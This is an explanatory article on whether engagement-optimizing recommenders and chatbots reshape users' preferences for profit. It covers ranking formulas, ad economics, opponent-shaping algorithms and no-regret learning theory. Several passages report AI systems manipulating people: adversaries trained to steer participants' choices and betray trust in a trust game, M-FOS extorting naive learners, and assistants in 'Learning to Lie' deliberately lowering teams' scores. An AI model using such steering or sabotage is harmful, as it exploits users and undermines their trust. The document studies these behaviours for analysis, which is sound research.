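# Engagement-optimizing recommenders and chatbots: do they shape users' preferences to extract surplus?

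## How engagement-optimizing systems work and why they are accused of extracting value

A recommender system is software that picks, from a very large stock of items, the few that a particular person will see. Recommenders choose the posts in a Facebook or X feed, the next video on YouTube or TikTok, and the rows of films on Netflix. Most learn from what their users do and rank items largely by expected engagement, meaning measured use of the service such as clicks, watch time, messages sent or return visits. Critics argue that this gradually changes what users want, in ways that earn the platform money and leave users worse off. The platform here means the company that runs the service together with the system it trains.

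Companies can also tune chatbots on user feedback, such as ratings of replies, and on whether people keep coming back. A chatbot writes its own answers instead of choosing among other people's posts, so the tuning affects what it says and how it says it.

### How a feed gets its order

Companies keep many details private, but the general design is public and similar across companies. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed it from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Automated moderation first removes prohibited items. A fast, rough filter then cuts what may be millions of remaining items to about 500 candidates. A larger model scores those candidates, a re-ranking step breaks up runs of near-identical items, and the user sees the top of the list. On X, one component collects candidates from recent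 posts by accounts the person follows, and another searches the whole network for posts that match the person's history, according to the documentation for its ranking code (X, 2026).

Scoring is the step that matters for the rest of the argument. For each candidate, a model estimates the probability that this user will take each of several actions if the item appears. X lists fifteen such actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on a post, following its author and reporting it. LinkedIn's feed targets staying on a post beyond a set time, as well as liking, commenting and sharing, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026). The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

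score = (weight of action 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × probability of action 2) + …

Actions that signal dislike can carry negative weights. On X, blocks, mutes and reports all push a post down.

In an invented example with three posts, a like has a weight of 1, a long view 0.5 and a comment 1. An engineer then raises the weight of a comment to 5.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a long view | Score, comment weight 1 | Score, comment weight 5 |
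|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Political argument | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Cooking tutorial | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The first set of weights ranks the tutorial first, then the photo, then the argument. The second set reverses the order. The user's tastes and the model's predictions are the same in both columns, and only how much the company values a comment has changed.

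In 2018 Facebook introduced a ranking formula with the stated aim of showing people more from friends and family. It gave a reshare thirty times the weight of a like, according to Arvind Narayanan's reconstruction in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). In 2019 Facebook realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Twitter, now X, was the first major platform to publish its formula, according to the Knight Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* One file in that release, if taken at face value, made a reply worth 27 retweets and a like worth half a retweet, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* One reply therefore counted as much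 as 54 likes. X's description of its 2026 system shows which weights are positive and which are negative, but not how large they are.

No platform's formula uses engagement alone. Thorburn and colleagues point out that platforms also add terms such as the probability that an item is low-quality news, and that some let an algorithm choose the weights to raise a single overall metric such as retention, the share of users who keep using the service.

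The system learns from its users' reactions, which become its next training data. LinkedIn first trained its existing ranking model on three weeks of feed activity, then updated it every day. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos, if videos average 20 seconds and half are skipped. Very little of this data requires users to say what they value. Platforms rely on signals such as swipes and pauses because they are far more plentiful than ratings or survey answers.

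### How attention turns into revenue

Most large feeds are free to users, and advertisers pay for them. The platform sells slots between the posts, so its revenue is roughly the number of ads it shows times the average price per ad. When users spend more time in the app, the platform has more slots to sell. Better predictions about who will click or buy make each slot worth more.

The income of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, closely follows this calculation. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported $59.4 billion from advertising out of $60.8 billion in total revenue. It showed 14% more ads than a year earlier at an average price 12% higher, and multiplied together, these increases account for practically all of the 27% growth in its advertising revenue. About 3.6 billion people used a Meta app on an average day in June, so the quarter's advertising revenue comes to about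 $16.50 per person, or 18 cents a day. With that many users, very small changes in individual behaviour are worth a lot of money.

Mark Zuckerberg credited Meta's recommendations with raising time spent by 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads, as BestMediaInfo reported in *Meta Q3 ad revenue jumps 26 per cent as AI lifts engagement* (2025). A year later, Meta (2026) told investors that its spending on AI was bringing in substantial extra advertising revenue through stronger engagement, better recommendations and more efficient monetization. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that companies tune feeds for session length and return visits because those metrics represent attention they can sell, so the feeds serve advertisers first and users second.

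That complaint doesn't involve any change in users' preferences. Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, model a monopoly platform that earns money from both subscriptions and ads. They treat an ad as an implicit price, a nuisance that people put up with in exchange for content. Each consumer has a fixed taste for quality and a fixed distaste for ads, and the platform designs its plans around how those tastes vary across consumers. Users can still lose out, because the platform in the model invests less in the quality of its content when ads become more profitable. A platform can therefore harm its users without changing their tastes, so the claim that it profits by changing them needs further support.

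### Short and long horizons

Whether a system is rewarded for changing its users depends on how far ahead it optimizes. A myopic system picks the item with the highest expected engagement right now. A long-horizon system picks items to maximize expected total engagement over weeks or months, which depends partly on how each item affects the person's later behaviour.

Suppose one video keeps a viewer watching for 10 minutes today and doesn't change their habits, so they watch 10 minutes on every later day. Another keeps them for only 6 minutes today but draws them into a new genre, after which they watch 12 minutes a day. A myopic system, which maximizes today's viewing, shows the first video. Over 30 days, though, the first yields 300 minutes and the second 354 (6 on the first day, then 29 days at 12), so a long-horizon system shows the second. The totals are the same whether the new genre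 is chess lessons or gambling streams.

Real platforms fall somewhere between the two. The scoring formula above is close to myopic because it covers only reactions to the item on the screen, but the people who adjust the formula look further ahead. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, then switched to expected watch time because the site had filled with clickbait thumbnails. Companies also run A/B tests, in which a random subset of users gets a changed algorithm. According to Narayanan, they then count how many of those users open the app on a given day and compare the result with a control group. If a company keeps the changes that bring people back, over many rounds it could end up with a system that alters its users' habits, even though no engineer planned it.

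A six-month test is too slow for most decisions, so companies mostly don't measure effects that build up gradually. Optimizing over a longer horizon also isn't automatically worse for the user. In an unusually long test, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, so focusing on the short term would have favoured pestering people.

### The extraction argument in five premises

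The argument that engagement-optimizing systems extract value from their users needs all of the following:

1. The system learns from its users, and its training or tuning rewards engagement.
2. Users are the weaker learners. The system can predict their responses and steer them.
3. The system changes what users want, and not only what they see.
4. Those changes raise the platform's payoff.
5. They leave users worse off by a defensible benchmark.

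The design of the ranking pipeline largely establishes the first premise for recommenders. The second premise is that the platform is better able to learn about its users than they are to learn about it. Users do learn which apps waste their time and which accounts to mute, but each of them sees only one feed, while the platform records billions of reactions. If both premises hold, the platform could shape its users even if no one intends it to. In the literature on learning agents, shaping means choosing actions for their effect on how another learner will change.

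The third premise separates this argument from ordinary complaints about advertising or clickbait. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline is mistaken about the content, but their tastes may not have changed.

Meta's results show that more engagement brought in more money, but they don't settle the fourth premise, which requires that some of the gain came from changed preferences. A system that got better at finding what people already liked would produce the same financial results.

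The last two premises also have to be true at the same time, because extraction means that the platform's surplus rises while the user's falls. If both gain, the system has helped the user develop a taste, as a good teacher or record shop might. The platform has made a mistake if both lose, as may have happened with Facebook's extra notifications.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm that maximizes clicks can get more of them by changing people than by studying them, because a more predictable person is easier to supply with things they will click on. He suggested that people with more extreme political views may be more predictable, in which case the algorithm could increase clicks by pushing users towards the extremes, without any understanding of politics. The argument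 depends mostly on the third and fourth premises.

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist, makes a similar accusation based on companies' business model in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that companies collect far more behavioural data than they need to run their services, turn it into predictions and sell those predictions to business customers. She says the most reliable way to predict behaviour is to intervene in it. Her argument is mainly about behaviour, and much of it would hold even if nobody's underlying preferences had changed.

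In August 2026 Meta announced an agreement with 52 US attorneys general to end litigation over a related accusation, that social media harms teenagers' mental health, with payments of up to about $18.59 billion. It also accepted measures to limit use by children and teenagers, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. The settlement does not establish that social media caused the harm. Because the litigation concerned harm, it has some relevance to the fifth premise and very little to the third.

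### Three ways to reject it

One possible objection to the third premise is that the feed only reflects tastes people already had, so someone who watches angry videos all evening liked them to begin with. Engineers do train the prediction models for accuracy, using patterns in past behaviour, and Narayanan notes that very little human insight about psychology goes into them. But past behaviour is partly a response to what earlier versions of the feed displayed, and the three-post example shows that the same tastes can yield opposite feeds, so at the least someone has to choose which tastes the feed reflects. Platforms also show people unfamiliar material to find out whether they like it, which Narayanan says may lead them to acquire new interests. He thinks it is a mistake to blame either the algorithm or users' natural behaviour alone, and that researchers are not close to untangling the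 feedback between them.

The effects may also be real but small. This is an objection to the second premise, and to any version of the third in which the changes are large enough to matter. Narayanan reports that on most platforms a user engages with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and that even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. He attributes this to people being hard to predict. A system that is wrong about a person's next tap about 95% of the time seems unlikely to have much control over that person. Narayanan replies that recommenders are accurate in the aggregate, and good at finding what will go viral or which niche audience will welcome a post. That explains how they make money, but it doesn't show that they can steer a particular individual. A low hit rate doesn't rule out steering either, because a slight push could add up over half a million videos.

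Someone could also accept the first four premises and deny the fifth, arguing that users change and the platform profits, but the users are better off as a result. The benefits are easy to find. Before Instagram introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds. A recommender can find videos about restaurants in a town too small to support a food critic, and people may be glad of an interest they would never have looked for.

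*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for them. Ranking by stated preferences instead reduced angry and partisan content, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers. In early 2021, Facebook built a model to demote posts that surveyed users had called bad for the world. The first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one. Both cases suggest that what keeps people engaged can differ from what they say they value. Whether users are worse off on balance depends on how much weight each should get.

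## Shaping a learner, and what exploiting one can earn

The second premise of the extraction argument is that a platform can steer its users because it learns better than they do. Research on shaping, including *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), deals with a simpler version of this, in which two programs play the same game repeatedly and at least one acts to influence how the other learns.

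Much of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each loses 1 point, and if both defect, each loses 2. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. In any single round, a player loses one point fewer by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the game repeats, players can respond to each other's earlier moves. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other's last move, which gives the other player a reason to cooperate.

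### Adding the other player's learning to the update

A program's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training adjusts the parameters of that rule. The ordinary method, the policy gradient, nudges each parameter in the direction that raises the program's own expected payoff. If each player has a single parameter θ, the update for player 1 is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁

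where V₁ is player 1's expected total payoff and δ is the size of the step. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call a player that uses only this rule a naive learner, because it treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings. Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting in every round.

Their alternative, LOLA, assumes that player 2 is about to take a naive step of its own, and maximizes player 1's payoff after that step. This adds one term:

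θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here η is the size of player 2's step. ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is what player 1 gains if player 2's parameter rises a little, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ is how much a change in player 1's behaviour alters player 2's incentive to raise it. Their product is the value to player 1 of steering player 2's next learning step in player 1's favour. With many parameters, the two factors become a vector and a matrix. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) describes the effect as aligning the opponent's learning step with the direction that most reduces one's own losses.

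Suppose a shop chooses a quality level x, which costs it x²/2, and earns 2 for each of the y units a customer buys. The customer's payoff is xy − y²/2, so buying is worth more to them when quality is high. A naive shop takes y as given, so its gradient is −x and it cuts quality to zero. The customer then stops buying, and both end up with nothing. LOLA adds η × 2 × 1 to the gradient. With η = 0.5, the gradient becomes 1 − x, quality settles at 1, and the customer's best response is y = 1. The shop now earns 1.5 and the customer 0.5, so the customer is better off than with the naive shop, even though the shop shaped their behavior purely for its own benefit.

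### Shaping over many episodes

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. It needs the other player's parameters, or an estimate of them, and it assumes that the other player is naive. That assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet, and *COLA* (2022) tries to fix this inconsistency.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for a model of the opponent's learning by treating that learning as part of the environment. Its method, M-FOS, plays a "meta-game" in which each move is the choice of a policy for a whole episode of the underlying game, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each episode, the opponent updates its own policy by whatever method it uses, and M-FOS makes its next move. M-FOS adds up its payoffs over 100 episodes and uses standard trial-and-error methods to find the sequence of policies with the highest total.

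Against a naive learner, M-FOS learned to play tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative. It then alternated between plain defection and a policy close to extortion, under which the victim still does better by cooperating but most of the gain goes to the extortioner. Each time the learner adjusted to the policy it had just faced, M-FOS had already switched to the other one.

A long-horizon recommender has much the same structure. A session on the app corresponds to an episode, the user's habits to the other player's policy, and engagement over several months to the total score. The recommender needs a reward that counts later sessions and enough user histories to learn from, but it doesn't need a theory of how people change.

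M-FOS differs from a platform in other ways too. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, it could read the other player's current policy directly, and it trained on thousands of parallel games against learners that all followed the same rule. A platform can't read a person's policy, its users differ from one another, and it can't restart the same person to try something else. The Coin Game experiment comes closer to a platform's situation. Two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. M-FOS saw only how the other player had behaved in the last episode, but it still scored 44.26 while its opponent, a standard reinforcement learner, scored −24.62. Two such learners playing each other averaged 4.25. Lu and colleagues mention recommenders only in a closing list of systems that M-FOS might one day shape, which puts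 the recommender in the learner's position.

### Equal and unequal players

Lu and colleagues also ran the main methods against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a score of −1 corresponds to constant cooperation and −2 to constant defection.

| Pairing | First player's average score | Second player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
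| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |

When both players shape, they come close to full cooperation. In the original LOLA experiments, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, against about 21% for pairs of naive learners. They also tested whether a player could gain by assuming that its opponent was a LOLA agent and shaping it accordingly. Both players did slightly worse, which suggests that players of this type may gain little from an arms race.

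Duque and colleagues (2024) later obtained similar cooperation from a simpler method called Advantage Alignment, which avoids LOLA's second derivatives. For each action, it multiplies how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far by how much the action benefits the other player now. Training therefore reinforces actions that help the other player when the interaction has gone well for the agent and discourages them when it has gone badly, which is close to tit-for-tat. The method needs an estimate of the other player's payoffs.

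Equality doesn't guarantee a good outcome in every game. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and both lose 100 points if they collide. LOLA tends to drive straight on to force the other driver to swerve. This succeeds against most learners, but when two LOLA agents played each other, they averaged about −86 points each.

Cooperation between equals depends on each player being able to punish the other for bad treatment. A naive learner can't do this, because it just moves towards whatever scores best against the other player's current policy. Whether it gains or loses from being shaped then depends on what is profitable for the shaper. LOLA's shaping raised the naive learner's score from −1.98 to −1.52, while M-FOS, which plans much further ahead, pushed it down to −2.14. Most users of a large platform are in a similarly weak position, because one person who closes the app in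 protest costs Meta, on average, about 18 cents a day in advertising revenue.

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimization methods and reported the better score for each pairing. With the other method, M-FOS averaged about −0.75 against the naive learner, which got −1.69. M-FOS still scored much higher, but the learner did better than it would have against another naive learner. So even in this small game, whether the weaker player lost out depended on how well its opponent had optimized.

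### Regret and the Stackelberg value

The naive learner's −2.14 is worse than it needed to be. If it had defected in every round, it would have averaged at least −2 whatever M-FOS did. Regret measures this kind of shortfall. Take the moves that the other player actually made, find the single action that would have earned the most against them, and subtract what the learner earned:

regret = (total payoff of the best single action in hindsight) − (the learner's total payoff)

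A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round goes to zero as the game gets longer, however the other player behaves. One simple method that achieves this, exponential weights, gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned so far. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a bound on this method's regret, which works out to about 0.02 per round with three actions, 10,000 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1.

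A no-regret learner would have avoided the worst of what M-FOS did. But the no-regret guarantee takes the other player's moves as given, so it doesn't cover how that player would have behaved if the learner had responded differently.

Many no-regret methods, including exponential weights, are also mean-based, meaning they nearly always choose an action whose total payoff so far is at or near the highest. Formally, for some small γ, a mean-based learner in a game of T rounds plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total trails another's by more than γT. With T = 1,000 and γ = 0.01, any action more than 10 points behind gets a probability of at most 1%. Payoffs from early rounds count as much as recent ones.

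The usual benchmark for what a second player could earn from such a learner without trickery is the Stackelberg value. This second player, the optimizer, commits to a strategy, which may be a random mix of actions. The learner sees the strategy and chooses its best response. The Stackelberg value is the most the optimizer can earn per round this way. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that under mild conditions an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner by playing the same mix (adjusted slightly to break ties) until the learner settles on its best response. A platform that fixed its ranking policy and let users adapt to it would be in this position. Excess payoff here means whatever the optimizer earns above the Stackelberg value by exploiting the learning process.

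Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg showed in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2018) how large the excess can be. In their model, a seller offers an item to the same buyer every round, and its value to the buyer varies at random. Suppose it is worth 2 or 3 with equal probability. At a price of 2, the buyer always buys and the seller earns 2 per round. At a price of 3, the buyer buys half the time and the seller earns an average of 1.5. The best fixed price is therefore 2, which leaves the buyer with an average gain of 0.5. But if the buyer uses a mean-based algorithm, Hartline explains in his review, the seller can design a sequence of auctions that takes nearly the item's full average value of 2.5. The buyer gains almost nothing and still has almost no regret, because no single way of bidding would have done noticeably better against those auctions.

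### A thousand rounds against a mean-based learner

Deng and colleagues showed that an optimizer can exceed the Stackelberg value even in a game with a fixed payoff table. In their example, the optimizer chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. The version below sets the small positive number in their table to 0.1. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff, then the learner's.

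| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer earns 2 if it plays Bottom while the learner plays Right. But a learner who expects Bottom prefers Mid, and the optimizer then loses 2. If the optimizer commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, the learner chooses Right or Left, and neither gives the optimizer more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

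Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far. (Real mean-based algorithms shift more gradually when totals are close, but the outcome is nearly the same.) The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom for 500, and ties break in the optimizer's favour.

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Totals for Left, Mid, Right at the end | Optimizer earns | Learner earns |
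|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 | 0 |

For the first 500 rounds, Left earns the learner 0.1 per round, so its total reaches 50 points while Mid's falls to −500. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses a point per round and its total drops to zero in 50 rounds. The best response to Bottom is Mid, but Mid's total is still −450, so the learner switches to Right. Mid's total rises by a point in every remaining round but catches up only at the end. The optimizer collects 2 points in each of those 450 rounds, for an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game. As the 0.1 in the table shrinks, the average approaches 1.

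The learner has earned 0 in total. Always playing Left would have earned −450, and always playing Mid or always playing Right would have earned 0. Its regret is therefore zero, yet the optimizer has earned 900 points more than the Stackelberg value.

The learner also hasn't lost anything by the same benchmark, because it gets 0 in the Stackelberg outcome too. The optimizer's excess payoff didn't come from the learner, so this isn't extraction. In the auction model, by contrast, the buyer's gain falls from 0.5 per round to almost nothing. A more demanding benchmark would be a learner who switched to Mid as soon as the optimizer switched to Bottom, which would have earned about 550. Proving that an optimizer can exploit a learner therefore doesn't settle whether the learner is worse off.

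### Learners that resist

The learner's mistake was to judge Mid by how it had performed against Top hundreds of rounds earlier. A stricter standard, swap regret, detects this mistake by looking separately at the rounds in which the learner played each action and checking whether another action would have done better in those rounds. Mid would have earned 1 point in each of the 450 rounds when the learner played Right, so the learner's swap regret is 450. A learner that kept a separate record for the rounds in which it played Right would have switched to Mid almost at once, and the optimizer's plan would have failed.

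Deng and colleagues proved that, in the long run, no optimizer can earn more than the Stackelberg value per round from a learner with no swap regret. Whenever such a learner plays an action regularly, that action is close to its best response to what the optimizer does in those same rounds. If the rounds are grouped by the learner's action, each group therefore resembles a Stackelberg game, and the average over the groups can't exceed the Stackelberg value. The same limit holds for every no-regret learner when the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, so that the optimizer can gain only what the learner loses. It also holds when the learner has just two actions, because having no regret then implies having no swap regret.

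A feed user has more than two options, and the relationship isn't constant-sum, because both sides gain from a good recommendation. In this theory, then, the user's protection would have to come from how they learn. Someone who judges an app by everything they have got from it over five years is close to a mean-based learner. They would be closer to having no swap regret if they looked at the evenings they recently spent on the app and asked whether they would have been better off doing something else.

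Hartline notes that even no swap regret isn't sufficient protection in games where players have private information that varies, or where one round consists of several moves in sequence. It can also take a long time to work. In his example of this, the learner forgoes a small amount, ε, by choosing the action that the optimizer prefers. If ε is 0.01 and the learner still has an average swap regret of 0.005, the optimizer can earn 0.5 per round in a game with a Stackelberg value of 0. A small regret can therefore sustain a large excess payoff when a mistake barely lowers the learner's payoff but greatly raises the optimizer's. Watching one more mediocre video could be a mistake of this kind.

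### How the excess payoff grows

In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an optimizer can't keep a constant advantage per round over a no-regret learner, but it can still gain something in total. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, worked out how much it can gain against a broad family of learners that includes exponential weights. These learners favour the action that has done best so far, and a step size η controls how strongly they favour it. The optimizer knows the payoffs and the learner's rule.

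An optimizer that repeats its safest strategy profits while the learner is still finding out which replies are bad. The excess grows in proportion to N/η, where N is the number of inferior replies the learner has, so slower learners lose more. An optimizer that alternates between two slightly different strategies profits because the learner adjusts to each change one round too late. For most randomly generated games, this excess is at least proportional to ηT, so in those games it is the faster learners who lose more.

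With one inferior reply and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, a step size of 0.001 gives a gain of 1,000 for the fixed strategy and 10 for the alternating one. A step size of 0.1 reverses these gains. At 0.01 both are 100, which is the learner's best compromise. In general, the learner's smallest possible loss grows like the square root of the number of rounds, so changing the step size affects which strategy works better against the learner but can't protect it from both. The constants matter in practice, however. For a game with three actions on each side, the constant in the alternating strategy's guarantee is less than a millionth, so the theorem establishes how the gain scales but not that it is large enough to matter.

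In October 2026 the same researchers added an exact accounting rule. For zero-sum games, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, proved that

excess payoff = learner's regret − T × (value of the game − what the optimizer's average play guarantees)

The optimizer's excess payoff is what it gains beyond the amount it could expect from its safest mix of actions. It equals the learner's regret minus what the optimizer loses when its average play departs from that mix. The paper illustrates the setting with penalty kicks, where the kicker (the optimizer) tries to go the opposite way from the goalkeeper (the learner). Suppose a goal is worth 1 point to the kicker and a save −1, and she sends 55 of 100 kicks to the left. A goalkeeper who always dived left would have held her to −10 points, 10 fewer than she could expect from an even split. If the goalkeeper's regret is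 12 points, the kicker's excess payoff is 12 − 10 = 2.

This rule depends on the game being zero-sum. If it applied to feeds, it would be reassuring, because a user with little regret could lose very little. But in the 1,000-round game above, the optimizer's excess payoff was 900 even though the learner's regret was zero.

The October paper also bears on the objection that people are too erratic to steer. In its model, unpredictability in individual choices is only a partial defence. The learners respond to noisy information and react less strongly over time. Under the paper's conditions, an optimizer that repeats one fixed strategy can gain no more than a constant amount, however long the game lasts. An optimizer that varies its strategy can still earn an excess that grows like the square root of the number of rounds, without ever observing the noise. This holds if it knows the learner's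 rule and can estimate the learner's average response well enough, and if some strategy can beat that average response.

### From the theorems to platforms

The optimizer in these results has a great deal of information. In the 1,000-round game, it must know the payoff table, that the learner is mean-based, and when the game ends. If it kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, the learner would move to Mid and the optimizer would lose 2 points per round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that in related work on contracts with learning agents, uncertainty about the end date can reduce the stronger party's advantage.

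A platform would have to infer most of this from behaviour, which can be very slow. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs games in which an optimizer needs exponentially many rounds to learn even its Stackelberg strategy against a particular mean-based learner. It can learn that strategy efficiently against a learner with no swap regret, so the learner that is safer from exploitation is also easier to learn about. M-FOS shows that trial and error can replace knowledge of the learner's rule in small games, given enough games to practise on. Large platforms have plenty of users to practise on, but it would take experiments on people to find out whether those users learn in any of these ways.

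More importantly for the extraction argument, the payoffs in these theorems never change. In the 1,000-round game, Left against Top is worth 0.1 to the learner in both round 1 and round 500. The learner's behaviour changes because its accumulated totals change, much as a person's habits and expectations might change while their tastes stay the same. The third premise of the extraction argument is that the payoffs themselves change, so that after months of gambling streams, the viewer values gambling streams more than before. The theorems neither support nor contradict this premise.

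The theorems show that an optimizer can profit from steering a learner whose tastes are constant, which is another reason why a platform's profits are poor evidence of changed preferences. If tastes do change, regret no longer has a single value, because the best action in hindsight may depend on whether it is judged by the viewer's old payoffs or the new ones. The theorems give no reason to prefer either set.

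## Are people the weaker learners?

An optimizer can exploit a learner only if it can find out how that learner responds. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested whether a machine can do this with people. They trained programs to steer models of human choice, then tried the programs on 660 participants in three tasks.

### Training a machine to steer people

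Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a recurrent neural network to predict each person's next choice from a running summary of what had happened so far. They then froze this network and used it as a simulated person to train a second program, the adversary. The adversary controlled what the simulated person saw or which choices were rewarded, and it learned by trial and error how to produce a particular kind of behaviour. They needed a simulated person because this training took hundreds of thousands of steps. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people. In two of the three tasks, the first network tracked each person's choices and passed its running summary to the adversary, which used it to choose its next move.

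In the simplest task, people chose between two squares 100 times, and each choice produced either a smiley face worth one cent or a sad face worth nothing. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay, aiming to make the person favour one of them, the target. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the session, so it couldn't simply put more rewards on the target. People still chose the target 70% of the time.

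In simulations, the adversary did this by rewarding the target several times in a row at the start, then only occasionally, which was enough to keep the simulated person coming back. It also used up the other square's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so those rewards went unseen. Some simulated people tried the other square, got nothing and returned to the target. The adversary learned to place a reward on the other square just after they left it.

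The steering didn't necessarily reduce people's rewards, though. Someone who pressed the same square in all 100 rounds would have collected exactly 25 rewards, whichever square it was. The result is therefore evidence of control over people's choices, which the second premise requires, but it is little evidence about whether they ended up worse off.

The second task tested attention. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of 350 rounds. This adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about the person playing. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people in the earlier data had made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people had to stay alert throughout. Changing the order alone raised errors slightly, from 9.5 to 11.7 per person.

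The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person played the investor, who received 20 units and could send any part of them to the trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the adversary could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled total. The investor needed a third of that total back to break even.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries for this game, one to maximize its own total and the other to make the two players' totals as equal as possible. The first began with high repayments to build trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone sent very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage them to send more. The second also began by building trust, but its later repayments were proportional to what people sent. When someone sent 10 units, for example, it returned about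 a third of the resulting 30, which left both players with about 20. People sent the second adversary more as the game went on.

| Task | People whose choices trained the model | People who faced the adversary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target 70% of the time, against 50% for an even split |
| Attention test | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
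| Trust game, self-interested adversary | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than the fair one, and more than random repayments did |
| Trust game, fair adversary | The same 232 | 155 | Smaller gap between the players' totals than with the self-interested adversary or random repayments |

The two trust-game adversaries used the same method and the same model of human behaviour, and differed only in what they had to maximize. A machine that can predict and influence people can therefore use that ability to exploit them or cooperate with them.

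*Learning to Lie* (2025) reports a similar pattern with AI assistants that advised teams of people. The assistant behaved normally for 10 rounds, then tried to lower the team's score for the next 15. Across 25 teams, average scores fell below the level projected from the first 10 rounds. An assistant that used a model learned from data did more damage than one that used a hand-built model of human thinking. Comparing scores with a projection is weaker evidence than comparing them with a control group, because scores might have drifted from the projection anyway.

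### Accurate models and good guesses

Dan and Loewenstein (*From choice architecture to choice engineering*, 2019) had designed the two-squares task for a competition to test whether "choice engineers", who use quantitative models of behaviour, could steer people better than "choice architects", who rely on general psychological principles. To illustrate the difference, they ran simulations with a Q-learner, a simple program that estimates from experience how much reward each option gives and usually picks the one with the higher estimate.

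| Reward schedule | How often the Q-learner chose the target |
|---|---|
| Target's rewards all at the start, the other option's all at the end | 55% |
| Fixed schedule, optimized for a Q-learner | 64% |
| Adaptive schedule, optimized for a Q-learner | 70% |
| Fixed schedule, optimized for a different model | 53% |
| Adaptive schedule, optimized for a different model | 52% |

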